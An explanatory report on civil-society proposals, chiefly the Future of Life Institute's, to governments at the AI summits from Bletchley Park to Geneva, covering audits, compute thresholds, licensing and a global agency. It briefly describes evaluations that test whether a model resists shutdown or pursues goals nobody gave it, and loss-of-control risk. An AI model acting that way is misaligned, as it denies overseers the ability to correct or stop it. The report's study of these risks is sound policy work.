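# Civil-society recommendations to governments on frontier AI safety: what was asked at the AI summits and what came of it

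## AI summits, the groups that address them, and how influence can be judged

Governments have met about once a year since November 2023 at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The British government convened the first, at Bletchley Park, to address "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth for June 2027. Civil-society organisations (campaigns, unions, rights groups, charities and independent policy institutes) write to the host governments beforehand to say what the summits should achieve. Some of their proposals resemble what governments later agreed, but it is harder to tell whether the proposals helped bring those agreements about.

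### The summits and their texts

| Place | Date | Official name | Host's theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, South Korea (United Kingdom as co-host) | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, sustainability, work, innovation and culture |
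| New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, Planet, Progress |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Bridging Innovation and Trust |

No treaty or charter governs the summit series, so much depends on the host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is a memo by thirty researchers that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. It found that the host had typically chosen the guests and that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. An update eighteen months later (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still described informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

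References to AI safety in the four summit declarations so far have declined, closely following the hosts' themes. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi, where governments wrote of "secure and trusted" AI instead. A word count is a crude measure, and one of the Indian working groups did propose a shared repository for safety testing. Hosts also have aims of their own that don't come from anyone's submission. President Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, observed in *France's AI Action Summit*. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, told an industry forum in September 2026 that it should above all advertise Switzerland to AI companies. He also wanted it to bring progress in international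 cooperation, with regulation kept to a minimum, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026).

Once the host has fixed the scope, officials negotiate a summit declaration, the text that governments endorse at the meeting. They do most of this in private, probably before the summit begins. The Bletchley Park declaration came out on the first of the summit's two days, so its wording must have been largely settled before ministers met. Governments' involvement can range from attending and observing to negotiating and drafting, as Velasco and colleagues pointed out. For the Geneva summit, Switzerland wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates is to host, as Blick reported in *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

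Ministers or leaders then endorse the text or decline to. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement but signed the one in New Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (Brookings, 2026) interprets the American signature in New Delhi as a hint that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures of global governance. Because the declarations are not binding, a government can endorse wording that it would never put into law, so a campaign achieves less by getting its wording into a declaration than into a statute.

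A summit usually produces other texts besides its declaration. On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing. In Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. A request left out of the declaration can still appear in one of these other texts, so whether it seems to have been met depends on which text it is compared with.

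### Who writes to the hosts

Some of the groups mainly fear catastrophe, either because people use advanced models to build weapons or attack infrastructure, or because developers lose control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. These groups ask for hard constraints on the developers of the largest models, and their proposals share several terms. An independent audit is an examination of a model or its developer by a body that the developer does not control. Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get a government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers by the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A capability threshold requires a developer to add safeguards or halt if testing shows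 that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would prohibit outright. Many of these groups also support AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up around the time of the first summit and have since renamed them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most persistent author of summit submissions in this camp, having sent summit hosts three sets of recommendations. In the first, *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), its leaders, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, introduced it as an independent non-profit that works to reduce "global catastrophic and existential risks from powerful technologies". The institute asked for audits before release, monitoring of large computing facilities and licences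 for large training runs. In 2017 it organised the conference at Asilomar, California, that produced an early set of principles for AI. In March 2023 it published the open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments; by its own count, more than 30,000 people signed.

Unions and rights groups mostly start from harm that AI systems and simpler algorithms already do to workers, benefit claimants and others subject to automated decisions. They want enforceable rights and representation for the people affected, and many of them suspect that talk of future catastrophe lets governments put off regulating present harms. After the Bletchley Park summit, an academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* likewise said that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" to leave well-established harms unregulated. The two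 camps overlap. The Future of Life Institute itself proposed a session at Bletchley Park on existing harms, with Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal as its cases. In both, authorities had used automated systems to pursue people for money that many of them did not owe.

Policy institutes tend to ask for institutions and procedures. Velasco and colleagues wanted a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next. They also wanted two tracks, one for the leading AI countries and companies on the governance of advanced AI, and one open to more countries on AI in the public interest. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* described a year of work after Paris on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems do what their makers claim), which ended in a report released in New Delhi. Policy institutes often have close ties to government,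 and they overlap with the campaigns and with the industry. Staff of FLI and Google DeepMind, for example, were among the thirty people who wrote the Oxford memo.

The simplest way to reach a host is a summit submission, a document of recommendations sent before the meeting, and groups start early. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* reports that at the New Delhi summit, sixteen months before Geneva, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said governments and civil-society actors had already begun to submit ideas for the Swiss agenda.

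Governments also ask civil society for views. The Swiss government invited the foundation ICT4Peace to run a launch workshop for the 2027 Geneva summit with forty participants, and ICT4Peace delivered the resulting report to the government in April 2026. An online consultation that fed into the report drew 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, and Swiss officials helped to moderate the roundtable, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) includes, among its recurring requests, transparency about how the agenda is set and how contributions feed into outcomes. Without such a record, outsiders can compare submissions with outcomes but have to guess how one affected the other. The Swiss cabinet set the summit's strategic direction on 12 August 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's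 *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). More consultations, open to civil society, are due before the summit under the label "Road to Geneva", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Invitations to the summit itself are scarcer, and attending costs money. In a discussion reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants asked most consistently for travel funding and help with visas, because the organisations closest to AI's effects in poorer countries can rarely afford to travel to Geneva. New Delhi was far more open than Bletchley Park (Brookings put attendance at 300,000, Singh and colleagues at about 600,000), but a pass to the exhibition halls does not give access to the drafting.

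Groups that are not in the summit itself can hold a side event or publish an open letter to put pressure on ministers through the press and public opinion. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) ran a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks, and India's technology ministry designated it an official pre-summit event.

### Three tests of influence

A government may do what a campaign group asked for reasons unrelated to the request. Suppose a group writes to a host government in March asking it to found a public laboratory for testing AI models. In November the government announces one, and the group tells its donors that it succeeded. The group may be right, but the minister may also have set the money aside in January, heard the same advice as the campaigners from the same scientists, or acted because of an accident in June without ever reading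 the letter.

Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed three ways of tackling it. "Preference attainment" compares what a group wanted with what it got. One version, which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied to fifteen legislative proposals of the European Commission, also takes account of where a government began. If *g* is the group's ideal outcome, *s* the government's starting position and *f* its final one, the score is

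|*g* − *s*| − |*g* − *f*|

or the distance by which the government moved towards the group. Put the invented laboratory on a scale from 0 (no public testing) to 10 (compulsory testing of every model). The group wants 10 and the host ends at 6. If the host began at 2, the score is 8 − 4 = 4. If its officials had privately settled on 6 in January, the score is 4 − 4 = 0, with the same letter and the same announcement. Outsiders seldom know the private starting point. And even a true score of 4 records only that the host moved, without telling anyone who or what moved it.

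The choice of baseline matters in real data too. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of interest groups in the European Union, found that assessments of success differed depending on whether they took account of the "reversion point", the state of affairs if no decision is taken. For example, a group that wanted a law and got a voluntary promise appears to have failed when the result is compared with its demand, but to have had modest success when it is compared with no agreement.

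Researchers using the "attributed influence" method ask the groups themselves, their rivals or informed observers which groups had influence. This takes little effort and can detect pressure that leaves no written record, but it measures perceptions. Groups may exaggerate their role to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reported that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they were weak and business was powerful, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations.

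"Process tracing" reconstructs, step by step, what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and what changed. Maria Green Cowles used it to study the influence of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, on the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. She based her case on the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the coincidence in time. The method's weakness is that some meetings are private, and a strict researcher may take the missing evidence to mean that the group had no influence. Dür concluded that preference attainment probably overestimates influence and process tracing underestimates it, and recommended combining methods.

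For summits, where the public record is thin, three tests make a workable combination.

A request can have influenced a summit decision only if it came before the host decided, which may be months before the announcement. A group whose request came later may still have made its case earlier in private. An early request is only weak evidence of influence, because dozens of groups ask for dozens of things before any summit.

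One test of influence is whether the outcome repeats distinctive ideas or wording from the request. Nearly everyone who writes to a summit host favours international cooperation, so its appearance in a declaration is not evidence that any particular group had influence. An unusual mechanism, number or phrase is much stronger evidence, but it can still come from a common source, and such sources are easy to find among people who work on frontier AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended Robert Trager, Duncan Snidal and Markus Anderljung to the British hosts as experts, pointed to a paper by Trager and colleagues for the design of an international AI organisation, and proposed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a speaker. Bengio went on to lead the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and all four men later signed the Oxford memo on the future of the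 summits. It is hard to credit any single letter when a host takes up an idea that circulates among people who know one another this well.

Testimony from officials that a request mattered is stronger evidence than the group's own claim. For example, the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* lists "helping set the agenda" for the summit among its AI initiative's achievements, based on the dialogue in New Delhi. The ministry's designation shows that the dialogue had official standing, but not that it changed the agenda. Officials' accounts can also be biased, since few like to admit that an outside group steered them, and some are generous to allies. The best testimony identifies a specific document, meeting and clause.

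A group can fail these tests and still have had influence. It may have blocked something worse, which leaves no trace in the final text, or shaped the agenda before there was a draft to compare. Methods that score closeness to the outcome also underrate groups with far-reaching demands, as Dür noted of one such method. For example, a group campaigning for licensing may move a government from doing nothing to adopting voluntary testing, yet score lower than a lobby that wanted voluntary testing all along and did nothing to get it.

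## How frontier risk reached the British agenda, March to September 2023

Timing is the easiest test to apply to the first summit, because the British government dated its published decisions. In March 2023 its AI policy was a white paper that set out a "pro-innovation" approach and five general principles. By early September it had called an international summit on the dangers of the most powerful models. In between, two public letters appeared, and ministers and AI companies had a good deal of private contact.

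### The letters of March and May

On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories said it already was.

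The pause would have affected few developers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. The letter's other requests included new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The institute repeated many of the letter's requests to the summit hosts in September.

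By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The Future of Life Institute also named Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories in its newsletter. Anyone could sign on the website, so the eventual total is a better measure of public attention than of expert opinion.

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* conceded that no laboratory had paused, but claimed that the letter had kickstarted "the conversation around existential risks from AI". The institute told the British hosts that the letter had led to hearings in the United States Senate, a formal reply from the European Parliament and a call from UNESCO for a global ethical framework, but did not credit it with any British decision.

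The second letter was a single sentence of 22 words. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and company heads wanted governments and others to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It contained no call for a pause, an audit or a law, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign but also makes its influence harder to trace.

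### Downing Street turns to safety

The government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce that spring with £100 million. Foundation models are large models on which developers build many different applications. According to *Advancing the Global AI Discourse* (2023), by the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, the Taskforce originally aimed to build British models and encourage firms to use AI, but turned to safety ahead of the summit.

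On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), described a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The prime minister had therefore publicly acknowledged discussing existential risk six days before the extinction statement came out.

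TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) makes the order of events less clear. In it, two people with knowledge of the meeting recalled that Sunak had surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the extinction statement, which was not yet public. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or the sources, whose account appeared some twenty months later, may have merged two memories. TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three men to the summit at the meeting, but the joint statement does not mention an invitation. If he did invite them, the government was already planning a summit before the extinction statement appeared. The pause letter could still have influenced that decision, but the extinction statement could have done so only if officials had seen it early.

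Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. In its press release, the UK government said that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. This referred to the extinction statement, and hosts seldom cite a civil-society text in this way. The reference shows that ministers found the statement useful for explaining the summit, and the statement may also have influenced how they framed it. The reference is weaker evidence that the statement caused the summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic", with lawmakers only beginning to consider how to respond to advanced chatbots.

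Sunak also wanted Britain to take a leading role. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he wanted to persuade President Biden of this, and that he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Future of Life Institute recommended a global agency and a CERN-like institution for AI safety in September, three months after the press reported Sunak's interest in similar ideas. Comparing only the institute's submission with British policy could therefore easily mislead a reader about who influenced whom.

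Later in June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all". He announced that the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce the same month.

### The five objectives and the September submission

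On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint research, including tests of what models can do and new standards;
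5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good worldwide.

Ministers confirmed the date in a statement to the UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). On 7 September they renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The Future of Life Institute dates its submission 10 September, six days after the government announced its objectives. In it, the institute refers to the government's "five strong ambitions", links to the 4 September announcement and supposes that preparations are "well under way". The submission responded to a scope the government had already chosen, so it cannot have put frontier risk on the agenda. It could still have influenced matters that were open on 10 September, such as the programme or the wording of the declaration.

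The letters of March and May came early enough to have influenced the five objectives, but little of their content reappears there. The objectives do not mention a pause, a moratorium, liability or the tracking of computing power. The third concerns steps that "individual organisations should take", which is closer to the voluntary actions that Sunak had discussed with the company heads in May. If the letters influenced the government, they probably did so by making catastrophic risk a respectable subject for a summit. The release of ChatGPT and the companies' own warnings also contributed to this, and the objectives do not show how much was due to the letters.

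Civil-society groups may also have influenced the summit's objectives through earlier private contact. The government described the objectives as the result of "initial stakeholder consultation", and Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state responsible for AI, had held a roundtable with a cross-section of civil-society groups the week before the announcement, which does not name them. A meeting so close to publication left little time to change the scope, whereas the heads of three companies had met the prime minister in May.

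The institute claimed some credit for the guest list, reporting in its newsletter that, "as encouraged by FLI", the government had confirmed an invitation to China. The submission had asked for China's inclusion, but the government may already have decided on it. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, credits the prime minister with "a very big call" on China. He does not mention any outside group's advice about the invitation.

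On the eve of the summit, Donelan used the UK government's summary of its consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), to thank businesses, academics and civil society for views that had "helped shape the conversation on AI safety". Her statement is too general to support any one group's claim to have had influence.

### Donors, fellows and advisers

Some critics say catastrophic risk rose up the agenda because of the money behind it. They mainly criticise Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

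*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main Senate allies on AI legislation each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows in government, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

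These reports document who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but any claim that the fellows changed policy is an inference. To show influence, a reporter would need evidence of what a senator intended before the fellow arrived and what the fellow then drafted or advised. The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Blumenthal's case only partly fits this concern, because licensing would restrict the companies too, though some opponents of licensing think it would protect large firms from new competitors.

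The British government's advisers overlapped somewhat with the campaigners. The Taskforce's advisory board had seven members. One was Bengio, who had signed both letters. Another was Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whom the Future of Life Institute also recommended to the British hosts as an expert on audits. Three were national-security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The other two were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit. Security officials have their own reasons to worry about AI that helps people make weapons or attack computer networks, so the board's interest in extreme risks needn't have come from campaigners or their donors.

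The Future of Life Institute is separate from Open Philanthropy and has ties to other technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up with Max Tegmark, according to Fortune's report on the pause letter. Its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. These links do not show how much of the institute's budget came from any one person.

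The argument about donors has continued since, and the critics disagree about who benefits from the money. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what a donor achieved. A reply in the same article defended the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks. The rights group AlgorithmWatch complains that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Sacks, by contrast, sees the same movement as a threat to the industry.

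Defenders also point to the companies' own spending. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the American federal government in 2022, as Lazzaro noted, about 24 times the Horizon Institute's initial grant. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobby on many subjects besides AI and the grant was a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent. A fellow inside a senator's office may also have more influence than a lobbyist outside it. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that donors worried about catastrophe were the dominant financial influence on technology policy in Washington.

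A second defence is that governments hired these people because few others understood the technology. Clifford made a version of this argument shortly before the summit in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (2023). He wrote that governments had "lacked the skills and infrastructure" to judge what AI systems could do, and that they could not let companies "mark their own homework". Clifford was defending a programme he helped run, but TIME's account of the summer's negotiations supports him. The government asked the companies for their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials found that they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake.

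The scarcity of expertise explains why a government would recruit from a small community, but it doesn't settle whether the recruits brought that community's opinions along with their skills. Most people who had spent years studying catastrophic risk did so because they thought it serious, so a minister who hired them for their technical knowledge would also have heard which risks they thought mattered most.

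### How officials explained the scope

The UK government said it kept the summit's scope narrow to avoid duplication. In its introduction to the summit, which the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) dates to 25 September, it argued that existing international processes and domestic policy were the best places to deal with other risks of AI, and that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative". Ministers gave this explanation three weeks after publishing the objectives, and unions and rights groups rejected it.

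Clifford gave a more positive reason. He said that countries had no shared understanding of frontier risks or of what to do about them, and that the next generation of models might make it easier to design biological and cyber weapons. He added that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment. He based his case on national security and national advantage, and did not mention the pause letter or any campaign group. He did cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned the United States Senate that powerful systems "could be misused on a grand scale".

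Martin's account is the most detached of the three, although he too thought the summit was a success. He found a "polite but fundamental disagreement" among the participants about what the problem was. Some feared human extinction, others were optimists, and a third group, including Martin, saw separate, manageable security problems. He warned that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" while neglecting the ordinary software flaws behind daily theft and disruption, and that talk of extinction could divert effort in the same way. The Future of Life Institute had itself warned the organisers against focusing only on existential threats.

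## The Future of Life Institute's proposals for Bletchley Park

By 10 September 2023 it was too late to change the summit's scope, but governments had not yet settled what they would sign or what they would do afterwards. The Future of Life Institute addressed both in its submission to Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan. Its leaders wanted the summit to produce a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks of AI were, recognition that some solutions needed a single global response, and acceptance that governments must intervene quickly, "including hard law where appropriate". The last went beyond the British government's five objectives, none of which mentioned legislation.

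### The draft declaration

The institute wrote a declaration for governments to adopt. It opens with three principles. Powerful AI could have catastrophic consequences through accidents, misuse or "structural problems", the public sector must lead in reducing the risks, and no country can contain them alone. The signatories would then agree to:

1. meet again in six months, and every six months after that;
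2. spend more public money on AI safety research;
3. develop national AI safety strategies;
4. set up a working group to draft a blueprint for a global agency on advanced AI;
5. encourage leading companies to share information with the British Taskforce, and welcome Britain's intention to let other countries benefit from its work.

Most of the substance is in the third agreement, because each national strategy would have to include seven measures:

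- standards for advanced AI, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- compulsory audits by independent third parties before the release of potentially dangerous systems;
- monitoring of organisations that hold large amounts of computing power;
- safety protocols to stop anyone developing, deploying or stealing systems with dangerous capabilities;
- limits on open release, again based on capability thresholds;
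- immediate improvements to cybersecurity at leading AI companies;
- changes to liability law to deal with AI.

The institute asked for licences for large training runs, and for a ban on releasing any system that fails its audit, in a separate roadmap for the period after the summit, not in the draft declaration. It did not explain why, but it may have expected governments to sign a milder text first and legislate later. A government could have accepted all five agreements in the declaration without promising to license anything, so the summit's results will look better against the declaration than against the roadmap.

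### Requests to particular governments

The institute asked Britain to invite all the major AI powers, including Brazil, China, India and Japan, and to have its embassies hold information sessions on AI safety in their capitals. It wanted companies that attended to submit their safety plans in advance for other governments to examine, and independent experts to balance the companies' views. The institute also asked for autonomous weapons to be kept off the agenda, because diplomats were already discussing a treaty on them elsewhere. It urged Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation, arguing that voluntary guidelines and separate rules for each sector could not manage risks to society as a whole.

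The institute mainly asked the other powers to share their experience and pass laws. It asked China to explain its new interim rules on generative AI to other governments, and the European Union to do the same for its draft AI Act, especially the rules on general-purpose systems. The EU should also be ready to change the Act if the summit revealed gaps, the institute said. It suggested that Spain describe its new AI supervisory agency, which the institute considered the first of its kind in the EU. It asked the United States to check that companies were keeping the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House that summer, and to "fast-track binding legislation". It also advised the United States and China to talk openly with each other about AI despite their rivalry, as countries do about climate change.

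The institute proposed sessions on catastrophic accidents and deliberate misuse, as well as the one on existing harms. It suggested Alexandra van Huffelen, a Dutch minister, and Catherine Holmes, who had led Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, as speakers on existing harms. It suggested Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for accidents, and Yoshua Bengio for misuse. To support the session on accidents, the institute cited a survey of 738 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of systems that surpass people in all domains before 2060. This forecast concerns AI's capabilities, so the claim that people might lose control of such systems needs a separate argument. The institute based that claim on the lack of any robust method for controlling them.

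The submission ends by recommending twelve experts on international institutions, audits and hardware. Seven had co-written at least one of the three technical papers the institute linked to for its main proposals. Another, Anthony Aguirre, was the institute's executive director but was listed under his university post. Two of the twelve worked for AI companies, Google DeepMind and Inflection AI.

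### Audits, release and monitoring

In the roadmap, the institute asked governments to write safety standards and set up national AI agencies with the power to enforce them. Before releasing a model, a developer would carry out a risk assessment based on its own tests and an independent audit. The auditors would check the model for dangerous capabilities and assess its controllability, meaning whether it reliably does what its developer or user intends. They would also assess its "ethical alignment", a term the institute did not define.

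*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers linked in the submission, describes such tests in more detail. It distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A capability test might check whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone build a weapon. A test of tendency, which the paper calls an alignment evaluation, might check whether the model resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. The paper advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves badly by itself. Testing would begin on smaller models before a large training run, then continue at intervals during the run and also after release.

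The Future of Life Institute wanted national authorities to require audits by private firms and to minimise conflicts of interest. It did not say who should choose or pay the auditors, which matters because a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that auditors would need skill, time, money and close access to the model, and warns that a shallow audit could give false assurance.

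The audit would determine how widely the developer could release the model. Anderljung and colleagues illustrated this with four invented systems:

| What the audit finds | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real doubt | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who receives the model's weights, and close monitoring for perhaps twelve months |
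| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but also predict pathogens that would evade them | Identity checks on customers, banned uses, limits on further training |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | None; the developer should consider deleting the model |

The institute proposed the same range, from fully open release to none, and made failure of the audit an absolute bar.

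Developers would also have to keep monitoring a model after release, because its abilities can grow without any change to the model. Users had already found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and that access to a calculator or search engine improves them further. The institute asked for a new assessment whenever such techniques significantly changed what a system could do, and for immediate withdrawal if the system behaved in an unacceptably dangerous way. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment about every three months and another before each large update.

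A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the computers on which the model runs. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model. The institute gave a different reason for limiting open release above a capability threshold, which was to keep powerful models from spreading to malicious actors.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to be careful even when no one was inspecting them. In the submission, the institute said only that adapted liability laws could dissuade company leaders from taking excessive risks. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) wrote in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that existing US law has significant gaps, because people harmed by AI may struggle even to establish a right to sue. They recommended new penalties for developers who break the rules on safe development and release.

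Much of this part of the roadmap closely follows *Frontier AI Regulation*, including the "standardised protocols" for release and the concern with "post-deployment enhancement". Similar language in a later government text therefore did not necessarily come from the submission.

### Why hardware seemed the easiest point of control

People can carry algorithms across a border on a laptop, but the most capable models need giant data centres with several thousand advanced chips. The Future of Life Institute called this infrastructure the "most amenable bottleneck for government intervention". The chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them as they are made and sold.

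Anderljung and colleagues considered a compute threshold a simple and objective first filter because developers know in advance roughly how much computation a model will need, while nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities it will have. The threshold would be measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and they gave 10²⁶ as an example, probably more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. More computation also tends to bring broader abilities, and developers that can afford that much can usually afford to comply with the rules.

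The institute proposed that governments first map the large concentrations of chips and their supply chains, then require developers to report large training runs, and finally license those runs. Trager and colleagues described how licences could reinforce one another. A developer would need one licence for each large model and another for itself as a company, and the operators of large data centres would need their own. An operator that rented chips to an unlicensed developer would face penalties and could lose its licence, which would give it a reason to turn such developers away. Trager and colleagues gave example thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre.

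A compute threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and a rule with a fixed threshold would not cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula. They also pointed out that someone could take a freely released model from just below the threshold and train it further, and thought that some lighter rules on open release might be needed for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

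Hardware controls also work much better for limiting how models are trained than how they are used. The institute noted that consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a finished model for destructive purposes. Limits on training therefore do little good if the developer publishes the weights or lets someone steal them, which is why the institute combined these limits with rules on open release and cybersecurity.

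### A global agency

The working group proposed in the draft declaration would have about six months to design a new agency, in time for a second summit, which the institute suggested holding in May 2024. Britain would provide a temporary secretariat. The agency would identify risks, promote common standards and help to enforce them. The institute did not design the agency in detail. It referred governments to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which had recommended using a global summit to start a six-month process to agree on a structure.

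Under that plan, an International AI Organization would certify countries by checking whether each country's laws met the common standard and were enforced. National regulators would license and inspect their own companies. Trager and colleagues based this on existing arrangements for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In aviation, the United States can bar the airlines of a country that does not comply with international safety standards.

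The agency's power would come from trade restrictions. Member countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law. International agreements often fail because each member hopes another will bear the cost of punishing an offender. Because the restrictions would already be in every member's law, members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

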